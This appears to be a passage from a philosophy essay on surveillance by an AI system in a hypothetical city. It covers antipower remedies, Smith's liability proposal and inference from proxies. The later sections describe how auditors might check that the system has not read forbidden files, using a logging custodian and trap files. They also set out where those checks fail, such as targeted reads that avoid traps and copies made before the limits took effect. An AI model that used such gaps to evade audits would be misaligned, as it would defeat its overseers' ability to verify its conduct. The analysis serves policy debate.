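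Hoye and Monaghan propose an offensive remedy and a defensive one. The offensive remedy is a dedicated "antipower" against surveillance. In the city, this might be an elected body that could order the system to delete records, disconnect from a database or stop making a kind of prediction. The defensive remedy is a stronger republican protection of privacy, which might keep clinic records away from the job exchange whatever the council wanted. The two remedies can conflict. A body that looks for improper surveillance needs to see who is watching whom, and if it kept copies of what it found, it would be watching people too.

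The philosopher Patrick Taylor Smith objects on neo-republican grounds to private technical attempts to block state surveillance, a position close to the one Hoye and Monaghan fear. He argues that the proper goal of such surveillance is to prevent domination, whether by the state or by private parties. An employer who locks migrant workers in a factory dominates them, and inspectors can't stop this if they aren't allowed to look. A company that encrypts every message in the country makes a decision nobody voted for on behalf of everyone, including those workers.

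Smith doesn't trust existing institutions. He proposes making technology companies legally liable so that they have a reason to side with civil society groups and protect the people the state might watch. In the city, the company that carried the resident's messages would have to pay her if it handed them over improperly, so it would have a reason to refuse.

This argument has much less force where the public doesn't control the watcher. Blocking a tax office that answers to voters might undermine something that protects others, but a resident who encrypts her messages against a system that nobody can stop looks more like someone locking her door. Liability would also help little if the company itself ran the system, or if she never found out that it had read anything.

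### Inference, and proof of not looking

A rule about which records the system may open does not stop it from working out what they contain. Suppose the city forbids it to read health records, and 2% of residents have a certain illness. The system notices a pattern of purchases that 60% of people with the illness show and 3% of other people do. For a resident with that pattern, the probability of illness is

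0.02 × 0.6 / (0.02 × 0.6 + 0.98 × 0.03) = 0.012 / 0.0414 ≈ 29%.

Then it notices a regular journey that half of the people with the illness make, compared with 5% of everyone else. If the two clues are independent within each group, the probability rises to about 80%, without the system having opened anything forbidden. Years of purchases and journeys would give it hundreds of clues, and the city could block the inference only by withholding most of them as well.

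The city could forbid the inference itself, but then someone has to check whether the system has made it. Engineers might train a probe to detect an estimate of illness in the system's activations. But the training examples would have to be labelled with residents' real health, so someone would have to read the residents' records to check that the system hasn't inferred what is in them.

Checking whether the system has opened a forbidden file is easier, provided that the system doesn't keep the log. A separate custodian could hold the files behind a short conventional program that records every request. Auditors would then need to trust that program rather than the system's own account. They could also have the custodian hide false files among the real ones as traps. If there were 100 traps and the system secretly read 5% of all files at random, the chance that it would miss every trap is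 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.6%. However, the auditors would notice only if the system acted on one of the false facts, and a system that targeted a single councillor's file would almost certainly open no traps.

None of these checks can show that the system has no copy from before the limits took effect, or that it hasn't learned the same facts in conversation. Limits are therefore much easier to enforce before a system has read people than afterwards.

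Bennett's emphasis on use can avoid part of this difficulty. If a verified program allocates vacancies using only qualifications and waiting time, the system's guess about the resident's health can't affect the allocation, so nobody has to find out whether the system has made one. The guess could still affect the system's advice to her about which jobs to apply for. Someone who believes that looking is itself wrong will not accept the verified program as a remedy, because the system may still have read the resident.
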